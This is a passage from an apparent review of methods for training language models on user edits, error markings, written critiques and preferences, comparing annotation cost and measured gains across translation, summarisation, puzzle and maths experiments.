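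Misra and colleagues also prove that the floor disappears if the developer repeatedly deploys the trained model, collects edits of its new drafts, and trains again. Each round multiplies the distance by at most 1 − γ and adds some error from the limited sample. Ignoring that error, two rounds reduce a distance of 0.5 to at most 0.02 when γ is 0.8. When γ is 0.1, it takes up to 22 rounds to get below 0.05. With this repeated training, total regret grows roughly as √T.

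For free text, γ may be close to zero, because few users would ever write one particular notice word for word. The lemma then guarantees almost nothing. The α condition is much easier to satisfy. An editor who always achieves 90 per cent of the possible improvement but never writes the very best notice has an α of 0.9 and a γ of 0. In exchange, coactive learning has to assume useful features.

### What the other two methods need

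The bound for DPO does not contain γ, so DPO's error can approach zero with enough edits, even if each edit is small. The bound does depend on *coverage*. The trained model has to judge pairs of its own responses and optimal ones, but it learns from pairs of the original model's drafts and users' edits. If it can be accurate on the training pairs but badly wrong on the pairs it has to judge, it needs many more edits. The number of edits needed also rises steeply if training is allowed to move the model far from the original.

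The published proof has a gap here. It treats the pairs in the data as if each edit came from the optimal policy regardless of the draft. A user who fixes one flaw at a time doesn't edit that way, and if she did, imitating her edits would reach the optimum too. For her, the coverage condition would have to refer to the pairs she actually produces.

Learning from edit distance needs neither the balance equation nor γ. Misra and colleagues fit a model that predicts the cost of a response, then train the policy to avoid responses that might have a high cost. The number of edits required depends on how complicated the possible cost functions are and on how often the original model gives the responses that the optimal policy favours. If the optimal policy always gives one response, the second factor is 2 when the original model gives that response half the time, and a million when it gives it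 once in a million tries. A learner that uses only the cost gets no information from the text of the edit, so this is the bandit problem again.

### Tasks with hidden preferences

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks adapted from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). In one task a model summarises documents, and in the other it writes emails from notes. A second model simulates the user and edits the results to fit a preference that depends on the source of the document. For summaries of Wikipedia pages, for example, the preference is for bullet points, parallel structure and brevity. The writing model is not given the preference or the source.

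Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 for both roles and did no training. In their method, CIPHER, the model describes the preference behind each edit. CIPHER stores the description and adds it to the prompt when a similar document comes up. Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails, compared with no learning. Methods that inferred a single preference for all documents did worse than no learning on summaries.

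A version given the hidden preferences reduced the edit distance by 86 per cent for summaries and 94 per cent for emails. On summaries, a full statement of the preferences helped far more than what GPT-4 could infer from the user's edits. But the simulated user edited according to exactly the same statement, and few real users could write one that complete.

### Strong and weak simulated users

Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on edits by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They simulated two kinds of user. The strong user edited a draft to satisfy every part of the hidden preference, while the weak user addressed only some parts, chosen at random. Both would accept the same final text, but the weak user takes more steps to get there, which corresponds to a smaller γ. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for each kind of user. They then tested every trained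 model for 200 rounds with the strong user and averaged the results of three runs.

They did not test the cost-based method, because it was too difficult to implement. They tested supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two combinations of them. The *early ensemble* trains one model on a weighted sum of the two objectives. The *late ensemble* keeps the fine-tuned model, the DPO model and the early ensemble, and uses a bandit algorithm that tracks their edit costs to choose among them during the 200 test rounds.

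The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. A value above 1 means the user made more changes than the draft had words.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
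| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for supervised fine-tuning fit the theory well. On summaries, it reduced the edit cost by 43 per cent with the strong user's edits and by less than 2 per cent with the weak user's. On emails, the reductions were 19 and 8 per cent. DPO did better than fine-tuning on the weak user's edits in both tasks, and its result on emails was the same for both users, as expected from a bound without γ.

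DPO's result on the strong user's summaries is harder to explain. After training on 20,000 thorough edits, the model's summaries needed 14 per cent more editing than the untrained model's, although training on the weak user's edits helped. Poor coverage could be the reason, but nobody measured coverage. Misra and colleagues report that models trained with DPO or the early ensemble tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. They cut off this repetition for all methods before scoring, and DPO still did worse than the untrained model.

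The early ensemble had by far the lowest costs on summaries. The theorems don't predict this, since they treat each signal separately. It may be because the DPO objective depends only on how likely the edit is relative to the draft, so training can make both less likely, whereas adding the imitation objective keeps the edit likely. On the weak user's emails, however, the early ensemble was barely better than no training.

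The late ensemble was not the best method in any column. Misra and colleagues recommend it because it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, but the gap was 0.159 against 0.161 for the early ensemble, which is no real difference given that it varied by about 0.04 between runs. The main patterns held when Llama 3.3 70B simulated the user at test time, including DPO's failure on the strong user's summaries (0.97 against 0.85 without training).

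Tests with a simulated user can show whether a training method recovers a preference that someone has written down, but not whether real users have preferences this stable, how often they bother to edit, or how much the original draft influences what they write. A simulated user may also edit when a person would not. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked to edit a draft, always changed something, even if the draft already satisfied the preference, so they had to add a separate step in which GPT-4 first decided whether any edit was needed.

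Comparing strong and weak users also tests the theory only roughly, because nobody estimated γ or checked the balance equation. A simulated user that always edits towards its instructions would probably violate the equation, since it would rarely make a good text worse.

In a small check by Gao and colleagues, three human editors revised 20 summaries without knowing whether each came from CIPHER or from the version that was given the hidden preferences. They left 60 per cent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 per cent of the others. But the researchers had told the editors which preference to apply to each summary, so even these edits did not reflect the editors' own tastes.

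## Experiments with human annotators: signal gained and effort spent

Regret bounds count rounds, so a round in which the user clicks a button counts the same as one in which she rewrites a page. But developers pay annotators for their time. If a model learns three times as much from a correction as from a rating, but the correction takes five times as long, the model will learn more from ratings for the same money.

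Developers usually justify training on preferences by pointing to the difficulty of collecting ideal responses. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), asking users for such responses at scale is "prohibitively expensive and cognitively demanding", and people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one. To test this argument, researchers have to time the annotators and train a model on what they produce.

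### Marking errors or correcting them

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) collected both corrections and markings for machine translation in *Correct Me If You Can*. In one mode, annotators edited English-to-German translations of TED talks until they were right. In the other, they only marked the wrong words by clicking on them. A marking provides more information than a rating because it locates the error, but less than a correction because it offers no replacement.

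The ten annotators were native German speakers with advanced English. Eight were studying translation or interpreting, and two were studying computational linguistics. Each handled 300 sentences, marking 100, correcting 100, and choosing between the two modes for the other 100. Each earned €100 for 2 to 4.5 hours of work, or about 33 cents per sentence.

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The estimated difference was 42 seconds in a statistical model that accounted for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths. Correcting also took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking.

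For the corrections, the researchers used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the edited sentence. For the markings, they trained the model on its own translation but gave every word a weight δ. Training then maximised

L = δ_1 log p(w_1) + δ_2 log p(w_2) + … + δ_n log p(w_n),

where p(w_t) is the model's probability for word t, given the English sentence and the German words before it. Unmarked words got a weight of +0.5, which makes them more probable, and marked words got −0.5, which makes them less probable. An earlier scheme used 1 and 0, so the model learned to repeat its good words but learned nothing from its bad ones.

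One of the English sentences was "It was a thick forest." The model translated it as "Es war ein dicker Wald", but German uses "dick" for a thick book and "dicht" for a thick forest. If an annotator marks only "dicker" as wrong, training makes the model less likely to write it after "Es war ein" but doesn't show what to write instead. In the study, an annotator asked for a correction wrote "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald." This supplies the right adjective, but it also replaces "Es war", which was fine. A model trained on this correction learns the wordier opening along with the adjective.

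The tests used a general translation model trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs. The researchers trained it further on each kind of feedback and tested it on 1,043 other sentences from the talks. All three scores in the table compare the output with a human reference translation. TER measures how much editing the output would need to match the reference, so lower is better. BLEU and METEOR measure overlap with the reference, so higher is better.

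| Feedback used for training | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All 1,035 corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All 1,042 markings | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random markings | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| Corrections reduced to one number per sentence | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| Markings reduced to one number per sentence | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |

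With the same number of annotated sentences, markings did as well as corrections on TER and BLEU and slightly worse on METEOR. Collecting all the markings took about as long as collecting one fifth of the corrections. When the two were compared at this equal annotation time, markings did better on two of the measures and equally well on the third.

The gains are small, though, and not all of them came from the annotators. Marking each word by coin toss produced 0.5 of the 1.2-point improvement in TER. The researchers also reduced each correction to a single number, based on the share of words the annotator had changed, and used it to weight the whole sentence. This did not worsen results on any measure, so these scores give no evidence that the text of the corrections was more useful than that number.

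The scores may understate the benefit of corrections, since a corrected sentence can be right and still differ from the reference. Three bilingual raters therefore compared 120 translations from each trained model with the original model's translations. Excluding identical translations, the model trained on corrections was better in 49.1 per cent of cases and worse in 34.7 per cent, while the model trained on markings was better in 43.0 per cent and worse in 36.4 per cent. Corrections did better than markings, but with so few translations the difference could easily be due to chance.

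The exact time saved by marking is also unclear. If correcting takes five times as long as marking, a difference of 42 seconds, then marking takes about 10 seconds, and all 1,042 markings took about three hours. Yet Kreutzer and colleagues report that markings became more efficient only after about 5.5 hours of annotation. Marking therefore probably took longer than 10 seconds, in which case the ratio was below five. Their conclusion that markings need "several orders of magnitude" less effort goes well beyond a fivefold saving in time or a twentyfold saving in clicks and keystrokes.

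### What annotators do when asked to edit

The annotators left 273 sentences (26 per cent) untouched in marking mode but only three in correction mode. The translations were of similar quality in both modes, so many of the edits must have been matters of taste, though some fixed missing words or wrong word order, which annotators cannot mark. When annotators edit nearly everything, a learner that treats each edit as an improvement, as in the library example, will often be wrong.

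Annotators also leave some errors in their corrections. One talk mentioned a program called "cadnano", which the model turned into "Caboano", and the annotator didn't change it. Kreutzer and colleagues found that annotators leave such errors when the sentence still reads smoothly and there is a more obvious error to fix elsewhere. A model trained on that correction is trained to produce the wrong name.

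Annotators agreed more about corrections than about markings. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's α on the share of words changed or marked in each sentence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Between annotators, α was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for markings. When the same person saw a sentence again, it was 0.82 for corrections and 0.52 for markings. The model still learned about as much from the markings, presumably because disagreements partly cancel out over a thousand sentences.

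When they could choose, the annotators marked 62 per cent of sentences. Yet most said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though marking paid more per hour under the fixed fee. Their most common policy was to correct when words were missing or out of order and to mark when a word was wrong. This suggests that a developer could save time by offering both.

Markings can also help without any training. For *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) hired three professional translators to mark errors in German translations of software texts. Llama 13B, which had produced the translations, then revised them. It changed 15 per cent of the marked words when its prompt contained the markings and 7 per cent when it didn't. The researchers checked the 100 sentences with the most changes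 to marked words and judged 67 per cent correct with markings and 32 per cent without.

GPT-3.5, a stronger model, changed 77 per cent of the marked words without seeing the markings and 78 per cent with them. The markings helped mainly by reducing the share of unmarked words it changed, from 16 per cent to 14. The annotator's time therefore brought much less improvement when the model could find most of the errors itself.

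### Imitation learning from language feedback

An annotator who wants to say "it omits the date" has nothing to click on and needs words. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, proposed a way to train on such critiques, which they later named *imitation learning from language feedback*. It has four steps:

1. A person writes a critique of the model's response.
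2. A model reads the prompt, the response and the critique, and writes several refinements.
3. A program selects the refinement that seems to follow the critique best.
4. Supervised fine-tuning makes the selected refinement more probable as an answer to the original prompt, without the critique.

The person only has to describe the improvement, and the model carries it out. This fails if the model can't follow the critique, so the researchers first tested whether models could remove up to three particular words from a sentence containing up to ten offensive ones and leave the rest alone. Only the largest models were usable, and even the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time. The version with about 6.7 billion parameters did so under 9 per cent of the time, and the smaller ones under 2 per cent.

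The first full experiment used 100 Reddit posts. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, summarised each post, two of the researchers wrote critiques, and InstructGPT wrote 20 refinements for each critique. A program picked the refinement closest in meaning to the critique, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen refinements. On 100 new posts, the fine-tuned model's summaries beat the Reddit users' own summaries 51 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half a win. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrefined summaries did so 44 per cent of the time. Each figure had a standard error of 5 percentage points, and one of the researchers judged the summaries.

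### Critiques, written summaries and preferences on the same posts

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, repeated the experiment with 5,000 posts and 31 hired annotators. For each post, the same annotator chose the better of two summaries, wrote a critique of the most important flaw in another summary, and wrote an ideal summary. This allows a comparison of three kinds of feedback from the same people on the same posts.

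The researchers timed these tasks on a separate set of 200 posts. On average, choosing the preferred summary took 61.5 seconds, writing a critique 182.5 seconds, and writing a summary 195.5 seconds. These averages exclude times under 20 seconds or over 7 minutes, so the true average for choosing may be lower. Writing a critique took about three times as long as choosing, and only 7 per cent less time than writing a summary. But the summaries were at most 48 tokens long, and critiquing a long report would surely save more time over writing one.

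This time the model wrote five refinements per critique, and the researchers selected among them by using the same model to check whether each had followed the critique. They justify the method with a target policy that gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(βR(y)), where R(y) is the response's quality and β sets how strongly the policy favours good responses. One cannot sample from this policy directly, but in principle one can sample refinements and weight each by its probability under the target policy, divided by its probability of arising as a refinement. The researchers cannot compute the second probability, so they assume it is equal for all refinements. They then let β grow without limit, which leaves only the best refinement y*, and training maximises log π(y*|x), where π is the policy being trained and x is the prompt.

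The derivation assumes that people write good critiques and that the model follows them. In a separate check, the selected refinements addressed the critique's main point 57 per cent of the time. Refinements written without the critique did so 31 per cent of the time, by luck or because the flaw was obvious.

The table shows how often human judges preferred each method's summaries to the annotators' own. The two columns come from separate evaluations, so only figures in the same column are comparable. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

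| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on InstructGPT's original summaries | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| InstructGPT, best of 64 summaries according to a model of the preferences | – | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements, best of 64 according to the same model | – | 50.8% |

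These figures are lower than the 51 per cent in the first experiment, partly because the comparison summaries were better. Judges preferred the hired annotators' summaries to those of Reddit users 72 per cent of the time.

Scheurer and colleagues conclude that training on refinements works better than training on human-written summaries. The lead is 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other, with a standard error of about 1.7 for each figure, so it would be safer to conclude that the two work about equally well. Even that is surprising, because judges rated the human summaries above the refinements. A likely reason is that the refinements were closer to what GPT-3 already wrote and therefore easier to imitate, which may matter more for training than quality does. Before training, GPT-3's average negative log-likelihood was 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries, and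 a lower value means the text is more predictable to the model.

Preferences scored 9 points higher than critiques and took annotators a third as long, but the difference in scores may not come from the type of feedback. The preference method generated 64 summaries for every post at test time and kept the best, while the fine-tuned models generated one. It also started from InstructGPT, which the researchers couldn't fine-tune, whereas the critiques were used to fine-tune plain GPT-3. Combining critiques and preferences worked better than using either alone, which suggests that each supplied something the other lacked.

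Much of the improvement came from asking the model to try again rather than from the critiques. Judges preferred refinements to the original summaries 59.4 per cent of the time when the model had seen no critique. This rose to 63.9 per cent with a critique and 69.1 per cent with selection.

Who wrote the critiques also mattered. A model trained with 100 critiques from hired annotators did worse than InstructGPT, whereas in 2022, 100 critiques from the researchers had been enough to clearly improve on it. Scheurer and colleagues think the difference arose partly because their own critiques often said what the new summary should contain, which made those critiques more like corrections.

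### Larger collections since 2025

Models with fewer than 175 billion parameters can now use critiques, contrary to an earlier finding. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models to write critiques and to edit responses based on them. They hired more than 7,000 annotators, who wrote critiques of 81,642 responses to general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. Other annotators used the critiques to produce 14,461 edited responses for training.

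Every critique had to start by rating the response as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, and then give details in 2 to 10 sentences. The data therefore pair each edit with a rough rating of the original response, much as Pour and colleagues added a pass/fail mark to a correction.

This feedback is labour-intensive, with at least four people working on every edited response. Three to five people critiqued each response, the researchers kept the three critiques that agreed best, and another person did the editing. The researchers excluded responses that most critics called perfect, because there was nothing to improve. They also excluded those that most called unhelpful, because they needed a complete rewrite, so the edits contain no examples of how to fix a really bad answer.

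In the early stages, many editors changed whatever they thought needed changing instead of following the critiques. The researchers had these edits redone and kept 3,274 of the originals as examples of bad editing.

A model trained only to imitate the good edits returned the response unchanged about 30 per cent of the time, even when the critique named a clear flaw. Wang and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of supervised fine-tuning. Human editors keep most of the original text, so a model that copies everything gets most words right. The researchers fixed this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to score good edits above bad edits and unchanged responses.

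To see what the critiques contributed, they trained a second editing model on the same edits without the critiques. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, responses scored 85.0 before editing, 86.4 after editing with critiques, and 84.5 after editing without them. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, responses edited without critiques scored higher, at 67.4 compared with 64.4. The Arena Hard scores have a margin of about 1.5 points either way, so the critiques plausibly help on hard prompts, but this is not certain. A model trained on the human critiques wrote the ones used at this stage.

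The researchers also prompted a general 70B model to edit its responses according to the trained model's critiques. Its score rose from 57.6 to 66.2 on AlpacaEval but only from 85.0 to 85.4 on Arena Hard. By 2025, a model well under half the size of GPT-3 could use critiques on easy prompts without special training, but it still needed training as an editor to use them well on hard ones.

HelpSteer3 compares editing with and without critiques, but does not show whether spending the same money on ratings would have produced more improvement. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) comes closer to an answer by measuring how long annotators take to give a preference with and without detailed comments on the same task. Choosing between two long responses took 419 seconds. Choosing and also annotating passages in both responses, including passages the annotator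 disliked, took 455 seconds, only 9 per cent longer. According to the paper, annotators already had to read both responses closely and find reasons for their choice, so recording the reasons added little work.

Detailed feedback adds little time once the annotator has read the responses, and reading takes up most of the time when the responses are long. The threefold difference between critiques and preferences in the Reddit experiment arose under different conditions. There, the critique was a separate job on a different summary, and the texts were short enough to compare quickly.

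Each disliked passage also yields a training pair for DPO or a similar method. The full procedure produced an average of 10.4 pairs per item, compared with one from a plain preference. The model won't learn ten times as much from them, because pairs drawn from two responses to the same prompt overlap heavily. But even if each extra pair were worth only a tenth of an ordinary one, they would justify 36 more seconds of annotation.

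Human feedback of any kind is expensive compared with model-written feedback. The Reddit experiment cost $40,000 including evaluations, or up to $8 per training post. *Text2Grad* (2025) puts the cost of model-written critiques of marked passages at about a tenth of a US cent per training sample.

### Gain per item and per hour

The studies measure gains in different units, so figures in the table below are comparable only within a task. For translation, the gain is the improvement in TER. For summaries, it is the increase in the win rate over GPT-3 trained on InstructGPT's original summaries, which required no new human feedback. The hours for summaries are extrapolated from the 200 timed posts to all 5,000. Dividing by the number of items assumes that each item helps equally, although later items usually help less. The gains for summaries are so close to the noise that their order could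 change if the experiment were repeated.

"No figure" means that none of these studies reports the numbers needed for a fair calculation. None of them asked annotators for plain ratings, so a developer who already collects ratings cannot use the table to decide whether to switch.

| Task and feedback | Time per item | Gain per item | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, correction | About 5 times as long as marking | 1.2 points per 1,000 | 0.7 points in the time taken to mark 1,042 sentences |
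| Translation, marking | About a fifth of the time for correcting | 1.2 points per 1,000 | 1.2 points in the same time |
| Summaries, human-written summary | 195.5 seconds | 0.3 points per 1,000 | 0.6 points per 100 hours |
| Summaries, critique | 182.5 seconds | 0.8 points per 1,000 | 1.6 points per 100 hours |
| Summaries, preference | 61.5 seconds | No figure | No figure |
| Long responses, preference | 419 seconds | 1 training pair | 9 training pairs |
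| Long responses, preference with annotated passages | 455 seconds | 10.4 training pairs | 82 training pairs |
| Any of these tasks, rating | No figure | No figure | No figure |

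## Training experiments that teach a model its own revised answers

A librarian who asks for a notice wants a good one straight away, so a model that improves only after reading a critique is of limited use to her. Scheurer and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their model to give its revised summaries at once. Recent experiments use the same method, but another model usually writes the critiques. Most of the training is also reinforcement learning, so the answers need scores as well as critiques.

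Song and colleagues call their version RL from Text Feedback. It is the most useful case to examine closely because they compare several ways of using the refinements to train the model to give a better first answer.

### What a pass/fail mark leaves out

The argument for critiques starts from the fact that a pass/fail mark provides at most one bit of information. If a model succeeds once in a hundred tries, the mark is nearly always "fail" and provides about 0.08 bits on average. Song and colleagues prove that if a model succeeds with probability ε, a developer needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to tell reliably whether a given small change to the model would help or hurt. Their model initially solved one type of puzzle once in a thousand attempts, so each such judgement would take about a thousand attempts.

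Finer scores lose information too. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos might both get 0.8, although they need opposite changes.

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a critique could shorten a learner's search. Suppose a solution has 10 steps with 5 options each, and only one sequence is right. A learner told only "right" or "wrong" has to search about 9.8 million sequences. If a critique locates the first error, the learner can work out the solution one step at a time and needs at most about 50 tries. If the critique also supplies the right step, the learner needs about 10.

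This calculation assumes a critic that always finds the first error and a learner that always understands the critique. A 200-word critique contains hundreds of bits, but most of them may concern wording. In Misra and colleagues' example with two possible descriptions, text was worth no more than a pass/fail mark. Experiments are therefore needed to measure the benefit for real models.

### From second attempts to first attempts

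Write x₀ for the prompt, y₀ for the first answer, x₁ for the longer prompt that adds y₀ and its critique, and y₁ for the refinement. R(x₀, y) is the reward for giving y to the original prompt. Song and colleagues want to maximise the *single-turn objective*,

J(π) = E[ R(x₀, y) ],

which is the average reward when the policy π answers a prompt x₀ without a critique.

The simplest approach, *multi-turn* reinforcement learning, is to reward both attempts in the hope that the first improves along with the second. However, nothing requires the model to apply what it learns from critiques to its first attempts. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, a model trained this way with GRPO got 63.6 per cent of its second attempts right but only 35.2 per cent of its first attempts. Ordinary GRPO without critiques reached 37.3 per cent on first attempts. The multi-turn model had mostly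 learned to use critiques, which it would not have in practice.

Song and colleagues therefore add a term that trains the first attempt on the refinements, a form of self-distillation:

ℓ(π) = E[ π(y₁ | x₀) / π_ref(y₁ | x₁) × A(x₀, y₁) ].

They call this a loss, although training maximises it. The numerator is the probability that the model gives the refinement without reading the critique. Training raises this probability for refinements with a positive *advantage* A, meaning a reward above some baseline, and lowers it for those with a negative one. The choice of baseline and reference policy π_ref matters a great deal.

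### When nearly every refinement succeeds

In GRPO, the natural baseline for a refinement is the average reward of the group's refinements. But the model then learns nothing from a group whose N refinements all get the same mark. If each refinement succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability

p^N + (1 − p)^N.

Song and colleagues use groups of 8. If 95 per cent of refinements succeed, all 8 will succeed in about 66 per cent of groups, and those groups give no update. The model therefore learns less from the critiques as they work better, even if all its first attempts still fail.

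They instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, so the baseline is 0.25. Each wrong refinement then has an advantage of −0.25 and each right one +0.75, even if all eight refinements are right. The advantage of a right refinement reaches zero only when all the first attempts are right and need no correction.

They also considered subtracting the first attempt's reward from the reward of its refinement. This usually makes updates noisier, and it gives no credit for a clean refinement of an answer that was already right.

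### Why they accept a biased update

The model writes the refinements with the critique in its prompt, but the objective is defined for the model without the critique. *Importance weights* correct for this mismatch. The weight is π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁), which is what the formula gives if π_ref is the policy that wrote the refinement. Suppose the model gives a particular correct answer 40 per cent of the time after a critique and 0.4 per cent of the time without one. The reward for that answer is then multiplied by one hundredth. With these weights, the average update points exactly along the gradient of J.

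The weights vary enormously. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the probabilities of a word fragment with and without the critique differed by about 14 per cent on average. Over a whole answer, these differences multiply to a factor of roughly 10⁶². A few refinements with unusually large weights can dominate an update, so the correct average is of little use to a developer who can generate only eight samples.

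Song and colleagues drop the weights altogether and use the update

E[ A(x₀, y₁) ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) ],

where ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes y₁ more probable. This is no longer an unbiased estimate of the improvement in J. It moves the model towards whichever successful refinements the critiques happen to produce, so if a critic favours one style of solution, the learner will probably adopt that style even if others work equally well.

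In tests on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, training with the weights was unstable, even when their size was limited. The version without weights did better, and the first-attempt baseline clearly beat the refinement baseline. Supervised fine-tuning on correct refinements did worse than either. When every first attempt fails, the baseline is zero and the new term is identical to supervised fine-tuning. The new term's advantage over fine-tuning must therefore come later, when some first attempts succeed and wrong refinements start to be penalized.

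The bias may even help, because a critique can contribute answers that the model would almost never have given by itself, and importance weights reduce the influence of those answers to almost nothing.

### Predicting the critique

The second method from Song and colleagues doesn't train the first attempt on refinements at all. Instead, it trains the model to write the critiques of its own answers. If c_h is the critique of attempt h, the loss is

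ℓ_critique(π) = E[ sum over h of −log π(c_h | x_h, y_h) ].

This term is small when the model would have written a critique much like the judge's. The developer adds it, with a weight of 0.2, to ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning.

Song and colleagues offer an analysis of why learning to criticise might help a model to answer, in which the same internal features serve both purposes. When successes are rare or all alike, training on rewards alone barely changes some of those features, whereas training the model to predict critiques can change them from the start. They prove this only for a simplified policy early in training, and they don't prove that the changes improve the model's answers.

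A model trained this way can also criticise and revise its own answers when in use. In tests with up to five rounds of this, the answers improved, but the gains levelled off after the first few.

### Results against training on rewards alone

All these experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. For each puzzle, a program generated 19,800 training examples and 200 test examples. The table gives results for first attempts, made without a critique. Puzzle and maths results are percentages, and writing is scored from 1 to 10. The names in brackets are the maths datasets used for training.

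| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
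| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Multi-turn GRPO is the fairest comparison, since it uses the same critiques and second attempts. Both new methods more than double its score on Knights and Knaves and on Shortest Path, but it already reaches 95 per cent on Binary Matrix, where the model has to work out distances in a grid. That last result contradicts Song and colleagues' general claim that rewarding both attempts hardly improves the first.

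The Shortest Path task shows how training on scores can get stuck. The model has to find a route through a grid or answer "infeasible" if there is none. Song and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO trained it to answer "infeasible" every time. When all eight answers to a grid are identical, they get the same mark, so GRPO has no difference between them to learn from. The model's score of 38.5 per cent may be little more than the share of grids without a route. A critique that points out a valid move can get the model to try a route instead.

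The gains in maths are much smaller, at 2 to 4 points over GRPO on MATH500 with one set of training problems and 4 to 8 with the other. On AIME24, the biggest gain over GRPO is about one extra problem out of 30. Song and colleagues say this is because the training and test puzzles are nearly alike, while the training and test maths problems differ more.

The story scores need some caution because they come from a language model rather than from readers. A rival method that rewrites the prompt instead of training the model raised the LitBench score from 4.20 to 8.25, well above GRPO. It therefore seems fairly easy to raise a model judge's score by tailoring the writing to that judge. On WritingBench, which covers many other kinds of writing and uses a different judge, the same method scored 5.30, below the untrained model. The new methods beat GRPO on WritingBench, but by less than a point.

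### "Incorrect" in place of a critique

A model that gets a second attempt might improve just because it tries again. Song and colleagues tested this by replacing each critique with a single sentence that called the previous answer correct or incorrect. They plot the results for Knights and Knaves and MATH500 but give no exact figures. Self-distillation did clearly worse on both tasks with only the verdict. With multi-turn GRPO, the critique made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves, which is expected because the method barely transfers anything to first attempts.

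Zhang and colleagues provide figures for a similar comparison, using a method they call Critique-GRPO. The model first answers a question several times. If any answer is correct, training proceeds much as in GRPO. If all of them are wrong, the model reads a critique of each and writes a refinement, and the method adds a few of these refinements to the group, preferring correct ones. If eight answers fail and one added refinement succeeds, the group's average reward is 1/9. The refinement then has an advantage of about +0.89 and each failure about −0.11, so the model can learn from a prompt from which it would otherwise have learned nothing. The method also gives extra weight to the parts of a refinement to which the model assigns low probability.

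The experiment compared three kinds of critique on two learners, each trained on 4,000 maths problems. The figures are percentages, averaged over eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that omits some of its scaling.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6 | 66.0 |
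| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" and the right final answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Step-by-step critiques beat Dr. GRPO by 4.4 and 3.8 points. A critique consisting only of the word "incorrect" achieved over 40 per cent of that gain. On Qwen2.5-7B, over 70 per cent of the difference between "incorrect" and a full critique comes from two small competition sets, where the model trained with full critiques solved two more problems out of 30 (AIME24) and three more out of 40 (AMC23). The reward also differs between the two versions, since it comes from the critic's verdict in the last row and from a program that compares final answers in the rows above.

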